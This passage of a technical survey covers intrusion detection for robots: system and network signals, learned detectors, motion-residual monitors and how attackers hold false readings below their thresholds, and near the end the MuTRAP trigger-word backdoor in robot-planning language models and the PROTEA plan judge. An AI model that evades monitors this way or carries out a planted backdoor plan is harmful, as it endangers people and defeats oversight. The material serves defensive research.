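Processor and memory load can reveal an intruder who does heavy work, such as mining cryptocurrency or flooding the robot with requests, but probably not one who copies a few files. Load also changes in normal use, such as when a robot enters a crowded room or its map grows.

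GPU load is more useful for detecting intrusions on robots whose normal workload is steady. A person detector that processes images of one size at a fixed rate should produce a fairly steady load, so a second model running in secret might be noticeable. A language model's load varies with how much text it reads and writes, which makes an intruder's computation harder to distinguish from normal use.

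Processors also have hardware counters for low-level events, such as completed instructions and cache misses, which occur when data is not in the fast memory close to the processor. Some attacks infer a secret from how programs share a cache, and these can cause unusual numbers of misses, but so can a software update or another busy program. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), eBPF programs can read these counters with little overhead. But there is little evidence that the counters reveal intrusions on robots, and the ROSPaCe dataset, described below, does not include them.

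### Nodes, publishers and connections

If a motor topic normally has one publisher, a second should trigger an alarm. An engineer may have connected a laptop, or a node may have crashed and restarted under a new identifier, but these innocent explanations are fairly easy to check. Counting publishers will not reveal an intruder who takes over the existing one, because the number stays the same.

Outgoing connections can reveal data theft or remote control. The G1 sent a small status message every 300 seconds, so a sudden stream of video to an unfamiliar address would have stood out. But new addresses and large uploads can also be harmless, because cloud services change their addresses and a robot may upload a large log after a fault. An intruder who sends a small file through the maker's own cloud service would be hard to detect from the destination or the volume.

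### Message timing

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) tested network signals on a physical TurtleBot3. A controller sent the robot 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi while it drove an oval path. Two kinds of network flood raised jitter from under 1 millisecond to 3–10 milliseconds, and the robot turned late or stopped. A monitor detected the floods from the surge in traffic.

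The researchers then put another computer between the controller and the robot and used it to change the speed commands. Jitter stayed almost the same, and packet loss rose or fell slightly with no clear pattern. A monitor that relied on those two measurements would have missed this attack.

To detect the altered commands, Gonzales and colleagues added a pattern to their timing. The controller changed the gap before each command by a random amount from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The robot then calculated the kurtosis of the last 250 gaps, about five seconds of commands:

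kurtosis = average of (gap − mean gap)⁴ ÷ [average of (gap − mean gap)²]²

Kurtosis is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and rises when there are more extreme values. The attacker's program delayed commands unevenly, which distorted the distribution. The robot raised an alarm when kurtosis fell below 2.0 or rose above 4.5. It detected all 20 attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 normal runs.

This method detects the delay, not the altered command, so it might miss a faster program that preserved the original gaps between commands. The normal gap was 20 milliseconds, so about one random change in six would have made the gap negative, which is impossible. Gonzales and colleagues do not explain how the controller handled those cases. The random changes made the command timing far less regular than the Wi-Fi did.

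To get between the two machines, the attacker had to alter the table that matches network addresses to hardware addresses. A simpler check, comparing this table with a stored copy, revealed the attack in all ten trials. With SROS2, the robot would also have rejected the altered commands. The researchers avoided encryption because of its load on small computers, but Brodie and colleagues' small computers received thousands of signed messages a second, so 50 should be manageable.

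### The signals compared

| Signal | What it measures | Attack that changes it | Innocent event that changes it | Cost of collecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New processes | Which programs start, and what started them | A hijacked service opens a shell | An update, a restart or an engineer's login | About 1% more processor time if programs start constantly |
| System calls | Files, devices and connections that programs request | An image decoder reads stored passwords | A rarely used feature | 7–9% if programs create files constantly; less on a quiet robot |
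| File and model hashes | Whether stored files have changed | An intruder replaces a program or AI model | An update, or a robot that keeps learning | Several seconds of reading for a large model |
| Processor and memory load | How much of each is in use | A flood or hidden mining program | A crowded scene or a larger map | Very low at a few readings a second |
| GPU load | How busy the graphics processor is | An intruder runs another model | A longer answer from a language model | Very low at a few readings a second |
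| Hardware counters | Instructions, cache misses and similar events | Spying through a shared cache | A new software version or a busy neighbouring program | Low, but rises with the number of readings |
| Nodes and publishers | Which programs use each topic | A rogue program publishes motor commands | An engineer's laptop or a restarted node | Extra network traffic if the monitor joins ROS 2 |
| Message rate and timing | How often and how regularly messages arrive | A flood, or a slow program that alters commands | Weak Wi-Fi or a busy processor | An extra copy of each message, or packet capture |
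| Outgoing connections | Destinations and amounts of data | Stolen video or remote control | A new cloud address or a large log upload | Low for a list of connections; higher for their contents |

No single signal in the table is enough to reveal an intrusion. New processes and unexpected publishers are good signals to start with because they are easy to record and an engineer can usually find out what caused them. Load is even easier to collect but gives weaker evidence.

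### ROS-FM and later eBPF tools

ROS-FM was an early attempt to collect robot network signals efficiently. Rivera (2021) developed it in *Securing Robots* as the successor to ROS-Defender, which had needed special network hardware. ROS-FM used eBPF to observe and filter traffic inside an ordinary Linux kernel, and it supported both versions of ROS.

ROS-FM handled packets in stages:

1. A small program ran as each packet arrived, before most of Linux's network code. It looked up the packet's addresses and ports in a table, then updated its counts or dropped the packet.
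2. If the table had no entry for the packet, a second program read the ROS information inside it to identify the topic.
3. The second program compared the packet with the developer's rules. One rule might allow only a navigation node to use the map topic.
4. An ordinary program outside the kernel managed the rules and tables, so new rules took effect after a short delay.

ROS-FM blocked unlisted nodes from any topic that had a rule and allowed all traffic on topics without one. It could also block a node that suddenly appeared to send from a different address.

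Rivera tested the ROS-FM monitor on a virtual machine. With one pair of ROS 1 nodes, it increased processor use by 660 per cent, mostly because compiling and running the monitor takes a fixed amount of work. With 80 pairs, the increase was only 1.6 per cent. For ROS 2, the increase ranged from 515 to 15 per cent. Of six attacks on ROS 1, ROS-FM blocked four that tampered with publishers or services and restricted the other two. Of four attacks that tried to exhaust resources on ROS 2, it stopped the network flood but not those that used up processor time, memory or disk space. Encryption also prevented it from applying rules that depended on a packet's contents.

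The more recent *ros2probe* uses a similar idea for observation only, to avoid the extra traffic that ordinary ROS 2 monitoring tools create. In its developers' tests, a standard ROS 2 background program increased the number of messages that nodes use to find each other 2.6-fold in the smallest network and 1.5-fold in the largest. When the network was near capacity, another tool's extra subscription made the original subscriber lose 38.5 per cent of its messages.

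The ros2probe tool copies passing packets and uses the nodes' announcements to identify which programs publish on which topics. It then copies data only from the topics an engineer selects and detects lost messages from gaps in the sequence numbers. However, it relies on unencrypted traffic, so SROS2's encryption could hide much of what it reads. It also misses data that programs exchange through shared memory. Its developers built it for debugging and did not test it against attacks.

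Outside robotics, eBPF security tools have become common. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and found a median processor overhead of 2.4 per cent and reported detection accuracy of 94 to 99 per cent. But 52 of the studies did not address the security of eBPF itself, including flaws in its verifier, and most of the tools had not been tried in real use.

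### How a detector learns normal behaviour

A monitor needs a threshold for how much each signal may change before it raises an alarm. *Anomaly Detection. Beta testers wanted*, a 2026 post on the Open Robotics forum, describes how tedious it was to keep adjusting these thresholds for a company that built dishwashing robots. A learned detector can set them from recordings.

Engineers first record the robot during ordinary work, when they believe nobody is attacking it. One common method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly picks a signal at random and divides the recordings at a random value. Suppose a robot usually sends 20 to 30 kilobytes a second and one reading shows 900. Random divisions will probably separate that reading from the rest within a few steps, so the detector gives it a high anomaly score. Another common method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the signals and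 then reconstructs them. It is trained to reconstruct normal readings accurately, so a large error suggests that a reading is unusual. With either method, engineers use additional recordings of normal work to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

These detectors are unsupervised, so nobody has to label examples of attacks. However, if an intruder is already present during recording, the detector may treat the intruder's activity as normal.

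A supervised detector learns from recordings that people have labelled as normal or attacks. It usually scores higher when the test contains the same kinds of attack as the training data, because it can learn the specific features of those attacks. For example, it may learn to recognise the packets that one hacking program produces, and then miss a similar attack from another program.

Many published tests use only kinds of attack that also appeared in the training data. Değirmenci, Kırca and colleagues (2023), in *ROSIDS23*, recorded normal and attack traffic in a ROS laboratory and extracted 82 features from it. *Detecting Robotic Cyber Attacks in Robot Operating System Networks* (2025) then compared fifteen models on this dataset. It divided the data into five parts with the same mix of attacks and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four, so every kind of attack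 in the test had also appeared in training. A harder test would leave one kind of attack out of training and check whether the detector still recognised it.

### ROSPaCe

Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues (2024) published *ROSPaCe*, which they describe as the first intrusion dataset for ROS 2. The data come from a system that uses cameras to monitor tram passengers, not from a moving robot. Every 200 milliseconds, the researchers recorded 25 values from the operating system, such as free memory and disk activity, and five from ROS 2, such as the number of publishers on a topic. They also recorded 452 features of the network traffic.

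A laptop on the same network carried out six kinds of attack, three of them specific to ROS 2. It ran 400 cycles of each attack, and each cycle consisted of 30 seconds without an attack, up to a minute of attack and time for the system to recover. The dataset has more than 30 million data points, 78 per cent of them recorded during attacks.

In their first test, Puccetti and colleagues shuffled the data points, trained the detectors on 60 per cent and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees, classified 99.6 per cent of the test points correctly. Isolation Forest reached 87.5 per cent, but a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 78 per cent. Isolation Forest's other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the normal points. The paper gives a "false positive rate" of 5.7 per cent because it divides the false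 alarms by all alarms, whereas the usual definition divides them by all normal points.

Shuffling helped XGBoost, because packets from a single attack could appear in both the training and the test data. The attacks also had obvious peculiarities. One flood used IPv6, a version of the internet's addressing system, and in one of the researchers' rankings the top network feature was one showing the IPv6 version. A different kind of flood might resemble the training data much less.

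The second test was more realistic. The researchers kept each attack sequence whole and allowed only one false alarm in 10,000 normal data points. They then counted the sequences in which XGBoost detected the attack at least once:

| Attack | Sequences tested | Sequences detected | Average time to first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nmap network scan | 162 | 160 | 6.7 seconds |
| Nmap flood | 8 | 8 | 0.2 seconds |
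| Metasploit flood | 105 | 65 | 13.1 seconds |
| ROS 2 reconnaissance | 78 | 5 | 5.6 seconds |
| ROS 2 node crash | 40 | 3 | 0.05 seconds |
| ROS 2 reflection (redirected traffic) | 78 | 2 | 20.1 seconds |

XGBoost detected only 10 of the 196 attacks specific to ROS 2. (The paper gives the detection rate for reconnaissance as 12 per cent, but 5 out of 78 is about 6 per cent.) These attacks were short and produced few data points, so missing most of them would hardly have affected the 99.6 per cent figure in the first test. But some crashed nodes, and occasionally the monitors too. A simple rule that raises an alarm when a required node disappears might have caught many of the crashes that XGBoost missed.

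### Moving a detector to another system

Labelling attacks for every new robot takes a lot of work. In *Securing Swarms* (August 2025), Boone and Afghah tried to transfer knowledge of attacks from one system to another. The labelled data came from the network of an industrial test rig that monitors a water tank, and the unlabelled data came from ROSPaCe, so they did not test transfer between two ROS 2 robots.

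Their method works as follows:

1. It groups the data from both systems into sequences of 25 records.
2. Two neural networks, one for each system, turn each sequence into a list of 512 numbers.
3. Training makes the lists for similar sequences more alike. In the water-tank data, similar sequences have the same label. In ROSPaCe, which has no labels at this stage, they are close together in time.
4. Another network tries to identify which system each list came from. The first two networks learn to make this difficult, which favours features that the systems have in common.
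5. A clustering program divides the lists into two groups, normal and attack.

The method was 98.98 per cent accurate on the water-tank data, although a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 93 per cent accurate. On ROSPaCe, its accuracy was 87.88 per cent. It found about 95 per cent of the attack sequences, but its scores imply that it also flagged roughly a third of the normal ones, which is enough false alarms that an operator would soon stop trusting it.

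The scores of the simpler detectors are not directly comparable with those of the new method, because their test data seems to have contained a much larger share of attacks. One of these detectors had a higher accuracy on ROSPaCe, at 94.67 per cent. It found every attack, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) equalled its accuracy, which happens when a detector labels practically everything as an attack.

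The comparison shows how much clean training data matters. Three standard detectors scored 87 to 95 per cent on ROSPaCe after training only on normal data, but 14 to 21 per cent after training on a mixture of normal and attack data. Attacks make up most of ROSPaCe, so the detectors probably learned to treat them as normal. On a real robot, attacks would usually make up a much smaller share of the data.

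Boone and Afghah also cite an experiment, presented at a neural network conference in 2025, in which Da Silva, Santoso and Zheng flooded a ROS 2 topic with messages. A supervised network detected the attack with 97 per cent accuracy, while the only unsupervised one, a type of autoencoder, reached 64 per cent. The supervised network was trained on labelled examples, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. But training on normal data alone may not produce a usable detector either, given the autoencoder's 64 per cent.

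### Tests on physical robots

A robot that does many jobs has a wider range of normal behaviour than a camera on a tram. Its processor load, connections and active nodes may all change when it switches from cleaning to carrying boxes. A detector could learn a separate model for each job, but someone would have to record enough normal work on each job.

The published tests on physical robots are much narrower. The University of South Australia (2023) reported 99 per cent success on a GVR-BOT ground robot, but against only one type of attack. Gonzales and colleagues (2026) used several attacks, but their robot followed only one path. *RobResilience* (2026) proposes a framework for keeping robots working under attack, but tested it only in simulation.

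The developer who posted on the Open Robotics forum had the same difficulty, and was asking for volunteers because the detector had not spent enough time on real robots. It performed well on recordings from drones, a small aircraft and a robot arm, but these contained faults such as damaged propellers, not attacks. It also ran for 200 hours on the developer's own servers without a false alarm, but servers don't face the changing surroundings and loads that a robot does. No published 2026 test appears to have measured an intrusion detector on a physical robot doing varied jobs, so the likely rates of missed attacks and false alarms in such use remain unknown.

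### Signals that survive root access

An intruder with root access can stop a monitor, hide a process from the list of running programs, or make a hash check return the old value. They can also falsify load figures, hardware counter readings and the list of ROS 2 nodes if the compromised computer collects them. Houssel and colleagues examined eight systems and five smaller tools for recording kernel events, and found that most could not rule out that an attacker had changed or suppressed the records. Reports about the robot's movements are no more trustworthy, since the false readings that Shen and colleagues generated often passed consistency checks.

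Event records that the monitor sent to another computer before the intruder gained root survive. Gonzales and colleagues collected theirs on a separate Raspberry Pi. Messages the robot sends after the intruder gains root may be false, but an unexpected silence is still a reason to investigate.

Equipment outside the robot can keep collecting trustworthy signals even if the robot's own software reports false ones. A router can record which servers the robot contacts and how much data it sends. Gonzales and colleagues also used a separate radio receiver, which detected forged messages that disconnected the robot from Wi-Fi. The robot could not have reported that attack over the same connection. However, a building's router cannot record traffic over the robot's own mobile connection, or commands from an attacker who joins the robot's access point, as was possible on the G1.

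On a partitioned robot, a monitor outside the Linux partition can record the timing and contents of messages that cross the boundary. The hypervisor can also measure how much processor time Linux uses. Root access to Linux does not let an intruder change these measurements, but the intruder still controls what the messages contain.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, stores and protects hashes of the start-up software as the robot starts. Another computer can compare them with the expected values before letting the robot join the network. Gonzales and colleagues' check added 314 milliseconds to start-up. It can reveal a cloned robot or altered start-up software, and it can cover AI models if the builders include their files. But the stored hashes don't change if an intruder breaks in after start-up, so a robot that runs for weeks without restarting could have passed its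 last check and still be under the intruder's control.

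## Which signals from the robot's motion and its AI model are useful

An intruder who breaks into a robot after start-up can leave its processes, files and network traffic looking normal. But if the intruder moves the robot, sensors can measure the physical effects, and a monitor can compare those measurements with the expected movement. The monitor can also examine the inference module's inputs and outputs, which may reveal a dangerous decision before the motors act on it.

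### Predicting the next sensor reading

A motion monitor needs a model of the robot's physics. For a wheeled robot, the model might use the current speed and the latest motor command to predict the speed a tenth of a second later. The residual, r, is the difference between the measured value and the predicted value. If the model predicts 1.00 metres per second and the wheel sensor reports 1.03, the residual is 0.03 metres per second.

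Residuals are rarely zero, because floors are uneven, sensors are noisy and no model is perfect. A monitor that raised an alarm at every large residual would go off at every bump. Many monitors therefore add up residuals over time. One common test, called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

Here |r(t)| is the absolute value of the latest residual, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The score S rises when |r(t)| is larger than b and falls when it is smaller. S can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset large residuals during a later attack. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

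Suppose b is 0.05 metres per second, the threshold is 0.5 and the monitor takes ten readings a second. A bump that causes a single residual of 0.30 raises S to 0.25. Normal residuals of 0.02 then lower S by 0.03 per reading, so it returns to zero within a second. A broken sensor that makes every residual 0.15 adds 0.10 to S per reading, so the alarm goes off at the sixth reading.

Suppose an attacker adds a false 0.04 metres per second to every speed reading. Without noise, each reading changes the score by 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, so S stays at zero however long the attack lasts. If the robot calculates its position from this speed, the position error grows by 4 centimetres every second and reaches 2.4 metres after a minute. Noise may push S up briefly, but S climbs steadily only if the average size of the residuals is greater than b.

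An attacker who knows the threshold, b and the latest score, S, can do slightly better by holding S at the threshold, as *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes. On the robot, a constant false offset of 0.05 would keep S level and add 3 metres of error a minute. Lowering b to 0.01 would cut this to 0.6 metres a minute, but the robot's normal residuals of 0.02 would then set off a false alarm about every five seconds.

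It is better to check position as well as speed. If the robot can match walls in its lidar data to a map, the same false offset of 0.04 metres per second makes the position residual keep growing. A monitor that allows half a metre of position error would detect the offset after 12.5 seconds, unless the attacker also falsified the lidar data.

### A detector for attacks from outside the vehicle

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a motion monitor for drones and small rovers, mainly to detect attacks that don't touch the software. For example, a loud sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency can make it report false rotation. Checking process lists and file hashes would not detect such an attack.

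The researchers call their rules control invariants, meaning relationships that should always hold between a vehicle's commands and its movement. They express them in two equations:

next state = A × current state + B × target

predicted output = C × current state + D × target

The target might be a 30-degree turn, and the output might be the vehicle's angle. A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that describe both the vehicle's physics and its control software. To find them, the researchers recorded 20 missions with each vehicle and used software to choose the numbers that best fitted the recordings. For the drone whose results they plotted, about five missions were enough.

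They then inserted a check into the vehicle's main control loop:

1. Predict the vehicle's angle or turning rate from its target.
2. Square the difference between the prediction and the sensor reading, then average the squares recorded since the current time window began.
3. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.
4. When the window ends, clear the average and restart the prediction from the vehicle's measured state.

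For the IRIS+ drone running ArduPilot software, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91. A steady roll (sideways tilt) error of about 9.5 degrees would reach this threshold, because 9.5 squared is about 90. The check runs throughout the window, so a sudden large error can set off the alarm almost immediately.

Choi and colleagues tested eleven combinations of vehicle and software, some real and some simulated. The monitor raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions with each. It detected every attack in another 20 missions, after 0.2 seconds on average, and slowed the control software by less than 2.3 per cent. The researchers also timed individual attacks on two real vehicles:

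| Vehicle | Attack | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ drone | False readings from the inertial sensor | 0.1 seconds |
| IRIS+ drone | One motor's signal replaced with a constant | 0.1 seconds |
| IRIS+ drone | A control setting changed sixfold | 1.1 seconds |
| Erle-Rover | False steering signal | 0.1 seconds |
| Erle-Rover | False GPS position | 0.6 seconds |

The drone still crashed in the first two tests because the monitor only raised an alarm. The researchers simulated all the attacks with extra code in the control software, so the tests don't show how well a real sound or radio attack would work.

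Winds of up to 25 metres per second, which is storm force, had little effect on the monitor's error, but changes to the vehicle matter more. A model made for a four-rotor drone predicted a six-rotor drone's movements badly, and even a single drone needed a different model when it ran different control software. A robot that carries loads would have a similar problem, since a heavy box changes how it moves. Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a separate model for each configuration.

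They also acknowledge that an attacker might escape detection by closely imitating the vehicle's normal behaviour, but they think this would be difficult for an outsider who didn't know the vehicle's mission and could influence its sensors only indirectly.

### Finding the faulty sensor or motor

An alarm is more useful if it identifies which part is misbehaving. *RoboADS* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2018) presents a monitor for misbehaving sensors and actuators (the parts that produce movement). The supporting algorithm, described in *Nonlinear Unknown Input and State Estimation Algorithm in Mobile Robots* (2018), uses the sensor readings and planned commands to estimate the size of the anomaly in each part. Such a monitor could report, for example, that the left wheel is turning more slowly than ordered, while a simpler one would report only that the robot is off course.

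The same group had tested an earlier version on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot with three sensors. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) reports that the average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1 per cent, and that detection took 0.40 seconds or less on average. The monitor checks which sensor readings fit the robot's commands and physics, and these results depend on at least one of the three sensors being uncorrupted. A simple majority vote would need two good sensors, because two sensors with the same false reading would outvote the third.

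### How an intruder stays below the threshold

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, gave their attacker much more access by replacing parts of the vehicle's control software with malicious versions that could read and change sensor values and motor signals. The attacker also recorded normal missions, and five to seven were enough to work out the monitor's model, time window and threshold.

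They tested the attacks against Choi and colleagues' method and against a monitor that used an extended Kalman filter, a standard way to combine predictions with readings from several sensors. In the simplest attack, the malicious code added small errors to the vehicle's angles and stopped before the total reached the threshold. The vehicles drifted off course without an alarm:

| Vehicle | Mission | Drift with control invariants | Drift with Kalman filter | Drift with both |
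|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixhawk drone | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Aion R1 rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m | 9 m |
| Simulated drone | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m | 8 m |
| Simulated rover | 50 m | 14 m | 11 m | 11 m |

Using both monitors was no better than using the stricter one alone, because the attacker could falsify the readings that both relied on. In simulation, a drone on a 5-kilometre mission drifted more than 100 metres. The researchers report that drift grew almost in proportion to distance, but also that it reached 30 metres on a 100-metre mission, so either the growth slowed or the drift at 5 kilometres was far more than 100 metres.

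Another attack delayed sensor data for periods shorter than the monitor's window. It made rover missions over 50 per cent longer and drone missions about 30 per cent longer. A further attack began when the drone changed from steady flight to landing. The model predicted this change badly, with errors of up to 11 degrees on the real drone, so the threshold had to be loose enough to allow for them, which let larger false values go undetected. One drone kept climbing after it was commanded to land, and a simulated drone crashed.

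A stricter threshold reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. With the settings that Choi and colleagues used for a Bebop 2 drone, the drift on a simulated 50-metre mission was 4 metres. Dash and colleagues warn that very strict thresholds would cause many false alarms.

These results are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues, who assumed an attacker outside the software. Their check runs inside the control software, so an intruder with this much access could simply remove it. The stealthy attacks matter more for monitors that run elsewhere but still depend on readings the intruder can change.

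### Newer ways to expose false readings

Dash and colleagues suggested using different thresholds for different kinds of movement, such as steady flight and landing, and varying the length of the window so that an attacker can't time delays to fit inside it. These changes would make false data harder to hide, but a constant error below the threshold could still go unnoticed.

The robot can also test its sensors by moving. Choi and colleagues proposed that a vehicle occasionally change its control settings and make a few manoeuvres, because an attacker who didn't know the new settings would find it hard to fake readings that matched the movement.

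*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) develops this idea for a drone with some trusted sensors and others that an attacker may have compromised. The monitor uses the trusted sensors to calculate the range of readings that would be normal. It also calculates a range for each combination of sensors that might be under attack. These ranges may overlap at first, so a reading could fit more than one. The monitor then makes small, limited changes to the drone's commands to push the ranges apart. Once they no longer overlap, the readings can fit only one range, which identifies the compromised sensors.

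Tian and colleagues tested this in simulation, with false satellite positions and false lidar readings. The method needs some secure sensors and a known limit on their noise. It also makes the drone deviate slightly from its route, so engineers must decide how much extra movement to accept. A delivery drone in open air can probably be allowed more than a surgical robot.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that continuously estimates the probability that each sensor is compromised. When an estimate is uncertain, the monitor probes the system for better evidence. It then ignores the suspect sensors and keeps using the others.

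Attackers' methods are improving too. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (October 2026) describes stealthy attacks designed without a model of the vehicle.

### Motor current and independent sensors

The current in an electric motor is roughly proportional to the torque it produces, so current is a useful check on what a joint is doing. Suppose a joint produces 5 newton-metres of torque for each amp, and the robot's model predicts that lifting an empty arm takes 10 newton-metres. The motor should draw about 2 amps. If it draws 3, something is adding 5 newton-metres of resistance, which could be a heavier load, a worn gearbox or a person in the way.

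Motor current can also expose a false position reading. If the joint sensor reports that the arm is still while the motor draws the changing current of a moving arm, one of the two measurements is probably wrong. Some robots already collect this kind of data, including the G1, which reports it in its status messages. But friction changes with temperature and wear, so a monitor needs a wide tolerance or a model that accounts for them. An intruder who controls the motor drive can also falsify its current readings.

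A second sensor helps only if the same attack can't corrupt both. Two cameras that share a driver are a poor check on each other, because an intruder who takes over the driver can change both images. A camera and a wheel sensor connected to different partitions are much better. On a warehouse robot, one trusted lidar connected to the safe partition could check the position that the AI partition calculates from its cameras and wheels, so engineers wouldn't have to duplicate every sensor.

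Robots can also check one another. *VCIDS* (2018) describes a system in which each vehicle compares its readings with those of neighbouring vehicles, without a central computer, and demonstrates it on a scaled test track. A robot that works alone could check its readings against a fixed camera in the building, as long as the intruder doesn't control the camera's network.

### Signals from the inference module

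Motion residuals stay close to zero when a robot correctly carries out a harmful order, as when VicOne's robot dog threw a punch at a flyer. To detect such orders, a monitor has to check the robot's decision as well as its movement.

The simplest check is whether the model's output is within a permitted range. A monitor can reject a joint angle that the arm can't reach, a speed above the limit or a sudden jump between commands. This check takes almost no computing power and catches many software faults. It is less useful for models that choose each action from a fixed list of values, as some vision-language-action models do, because every value on the list is normally within range. It also misses dangerous sequences in which every movement is permitted.

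Another signal is how much the model's output varies for the same image and instruction. Many newer models generate a movement from random noise, so each run can give a different result. A monitor could run the model five times and measure how far apart the movements are. If all five put the gripper within a centimetre of the same spot, the model is consistent. A spread of 20 centimetres may mean it has failed to locate the object, but it may also mean there are two good ways to reach around a cup. Running the model five times can take up to five times as much computing.

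Some models allow a version of this check that needs less computation. They predict a short series of movements at once, and the robot carries out only part of it before the model runs again. A monitor can compare the unused part of the old series with the start of the new one. A large difference may mean that the predicted movements changed for no good reason, or that someone has just walked into view.

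A monitor with access to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can look for patterns that come before failures. Engineers record activations while the robot attempts tasks, label each attempt as a success or a failure, and train a small classifier to distinguish the two. The classifier can run alongside the model with little extra computation. However, engineers need to record enough failures safely to train it, and it may stop working after the model is updated. It can't be used when the model runs on a supplier's server that returns only the finished answer.

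A monitor can use the same access to detect unfamiliar inputs. A vision model converts each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor can measure how far that list is from the lists produced by the training images. Both a kitchen with unusual lighting and a poster designed to mislead the robot may produce lists far from any of these. Because the robot might still work well in the kitchen, this signal is a better reason for caution than for an emergency stop. A careful attacker may also be able to design an image whose numbers stay close to normal.

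Inference time is easy to measure from outside the model. If a model that normally answers in 100 milliseconds takes 400, it may be handling a longer instruction, or it may be sharing the graphics processor with an intruder's program. Some attacks also try to make the robot freeze. A timer outside the AI partition can detect a late answer whatever the cause, as the one on the Furuta pendulum did.

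A monitor can also use a world model, an AI model that predicts the results of an action. If the predicted video shows a glass falling off the table, the robot can reject the action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a world model can be confident and wrong, so that a dangerous action appears to have passed a safety check. A world model trained on the same data as the robot's AI may well make the same mistakes.

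*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists runtime monitoring as one of the main defences for working robots, along with limits on decisions and physical fail-safes. It warns that small errors build up over a long task and that a slow check can make a correct decision useless. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 defence records, which concentrate on checking actions and monitoring robots at work. It found much less research on protecting a robot's long-term memory or its network software.

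A failure detector's usefulness depends on how early it warns and how often it raises false alarms, as well as on its detection rate. A warning half a second before an arm drops a glass is early enough if the arm can stop in 0.2 seconds, but too late if a person has to respond. If a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a detector that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 10 per cent of successful attempts will give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones.

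### Trigger words that change a plan

Most of these signals depend on the model being uncertain, responding slowly or behaving unusually when something is wrong. A backdoor, a harmful behaviour that an attacker hides in a model during training, may cause none of these signs. The model behaves normally until it receives a trigger, such as a particular word.

Researchers at Binghamton University studied this in language models that plan a robot's tasks. They presented the attack and a defence at the robotics conference IROS 2026, according to *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, October 2026).

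*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack. Many robots use a general-purpose language model on a central server, with a small add-on that adapts it to the robot's job. The researchers assumed that the attacker could tamper with the add-on's training or supply its training data, but couldn't change the central model or the robot. This assumption is plausible when a robot maker buys training data or hires another company to do the training.

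They tried the attack on seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When a request contained either of two trigger words, the models produced the complete harmful sequence 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Without a trigger, they behaved safely in more than 99 per cent of cases. The researchers also trained versions with 10 and 20 triggers, and even the least reliable trigger worked more than 97 per cent of the time.

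The compromised planners still did ordinary work. The researchers ran plans for six household tasks, such as reading a book and turning on a light, in a simulator. All five models had a slightly higher average success rate after the attack than before, but results for individual tasks varied widely. One model's success rate at working on a computer fell from 97 to 62 per cent, while its success rate at watching television rose from 5 to 51 per cent. An owner would probably not recognise such changes as signs of a backdoor.

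In a laboratory demonstration, researchers asked a robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple and added a nonsense word to the request. The robot put a toy apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand.

Most of the signals above would probably not have revealed this attack. The arm moved as ordered, and each movement was within its normal range. The planner produced the harmful plan so reliably that its answers would have matched if it were asked repeatedly. Comparing file hashes wouldn't have helped if the backdoor was already in the add-on when the maker recorded its hash. A check for unfamiliar input might have flagged the nonsense word, but an attacker could choose an ordinary word, and owners often use names that weren't in a model's training data.

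One small sign of the backdoor was that, in the versions with many triggers, words that weren't triggers set off the harmful plan in 1.6 to 2.5 per cent of cases. Testing the planner with hundreds of random words might therefore reveal the problem before the robot goes on sale.

### PROTEA's checks on each step

The most obvious evidence in the apple demonstration was the plan, which ended with an instruction to cut a hand. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to judge whether a robot's plan is harmful.

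Some harmful plans are hard to recognise because each step looks innocent. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, put the cup on a table and later use it to serve coffee, with many harmless steps in between. PROTEA handles this as follows:

1. It removes objects that have nothing to do with the plan from its description of the room.
2. It gives the judge the next action, the state of the remaining objects and a list of earlier actions.
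3. If the judge considers the action harmful, the robot stops.
4. If not, the language model works out how the action would change the room, and PROTEA saves the result for the next step.

In the coffee example, the saved description should record that the cup contains bleach. The judge doesn't receive the owner's original request, so a trigger word in that request wouldn't reach it.

To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviours into them. They wrote 91 such behaviours, including putting a metal fork in a microwave and throwing away a phone. In the hardest plans, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge read the whole plan once. The results below give each judge's precision and its recall, the share of harmful plans that it caught:

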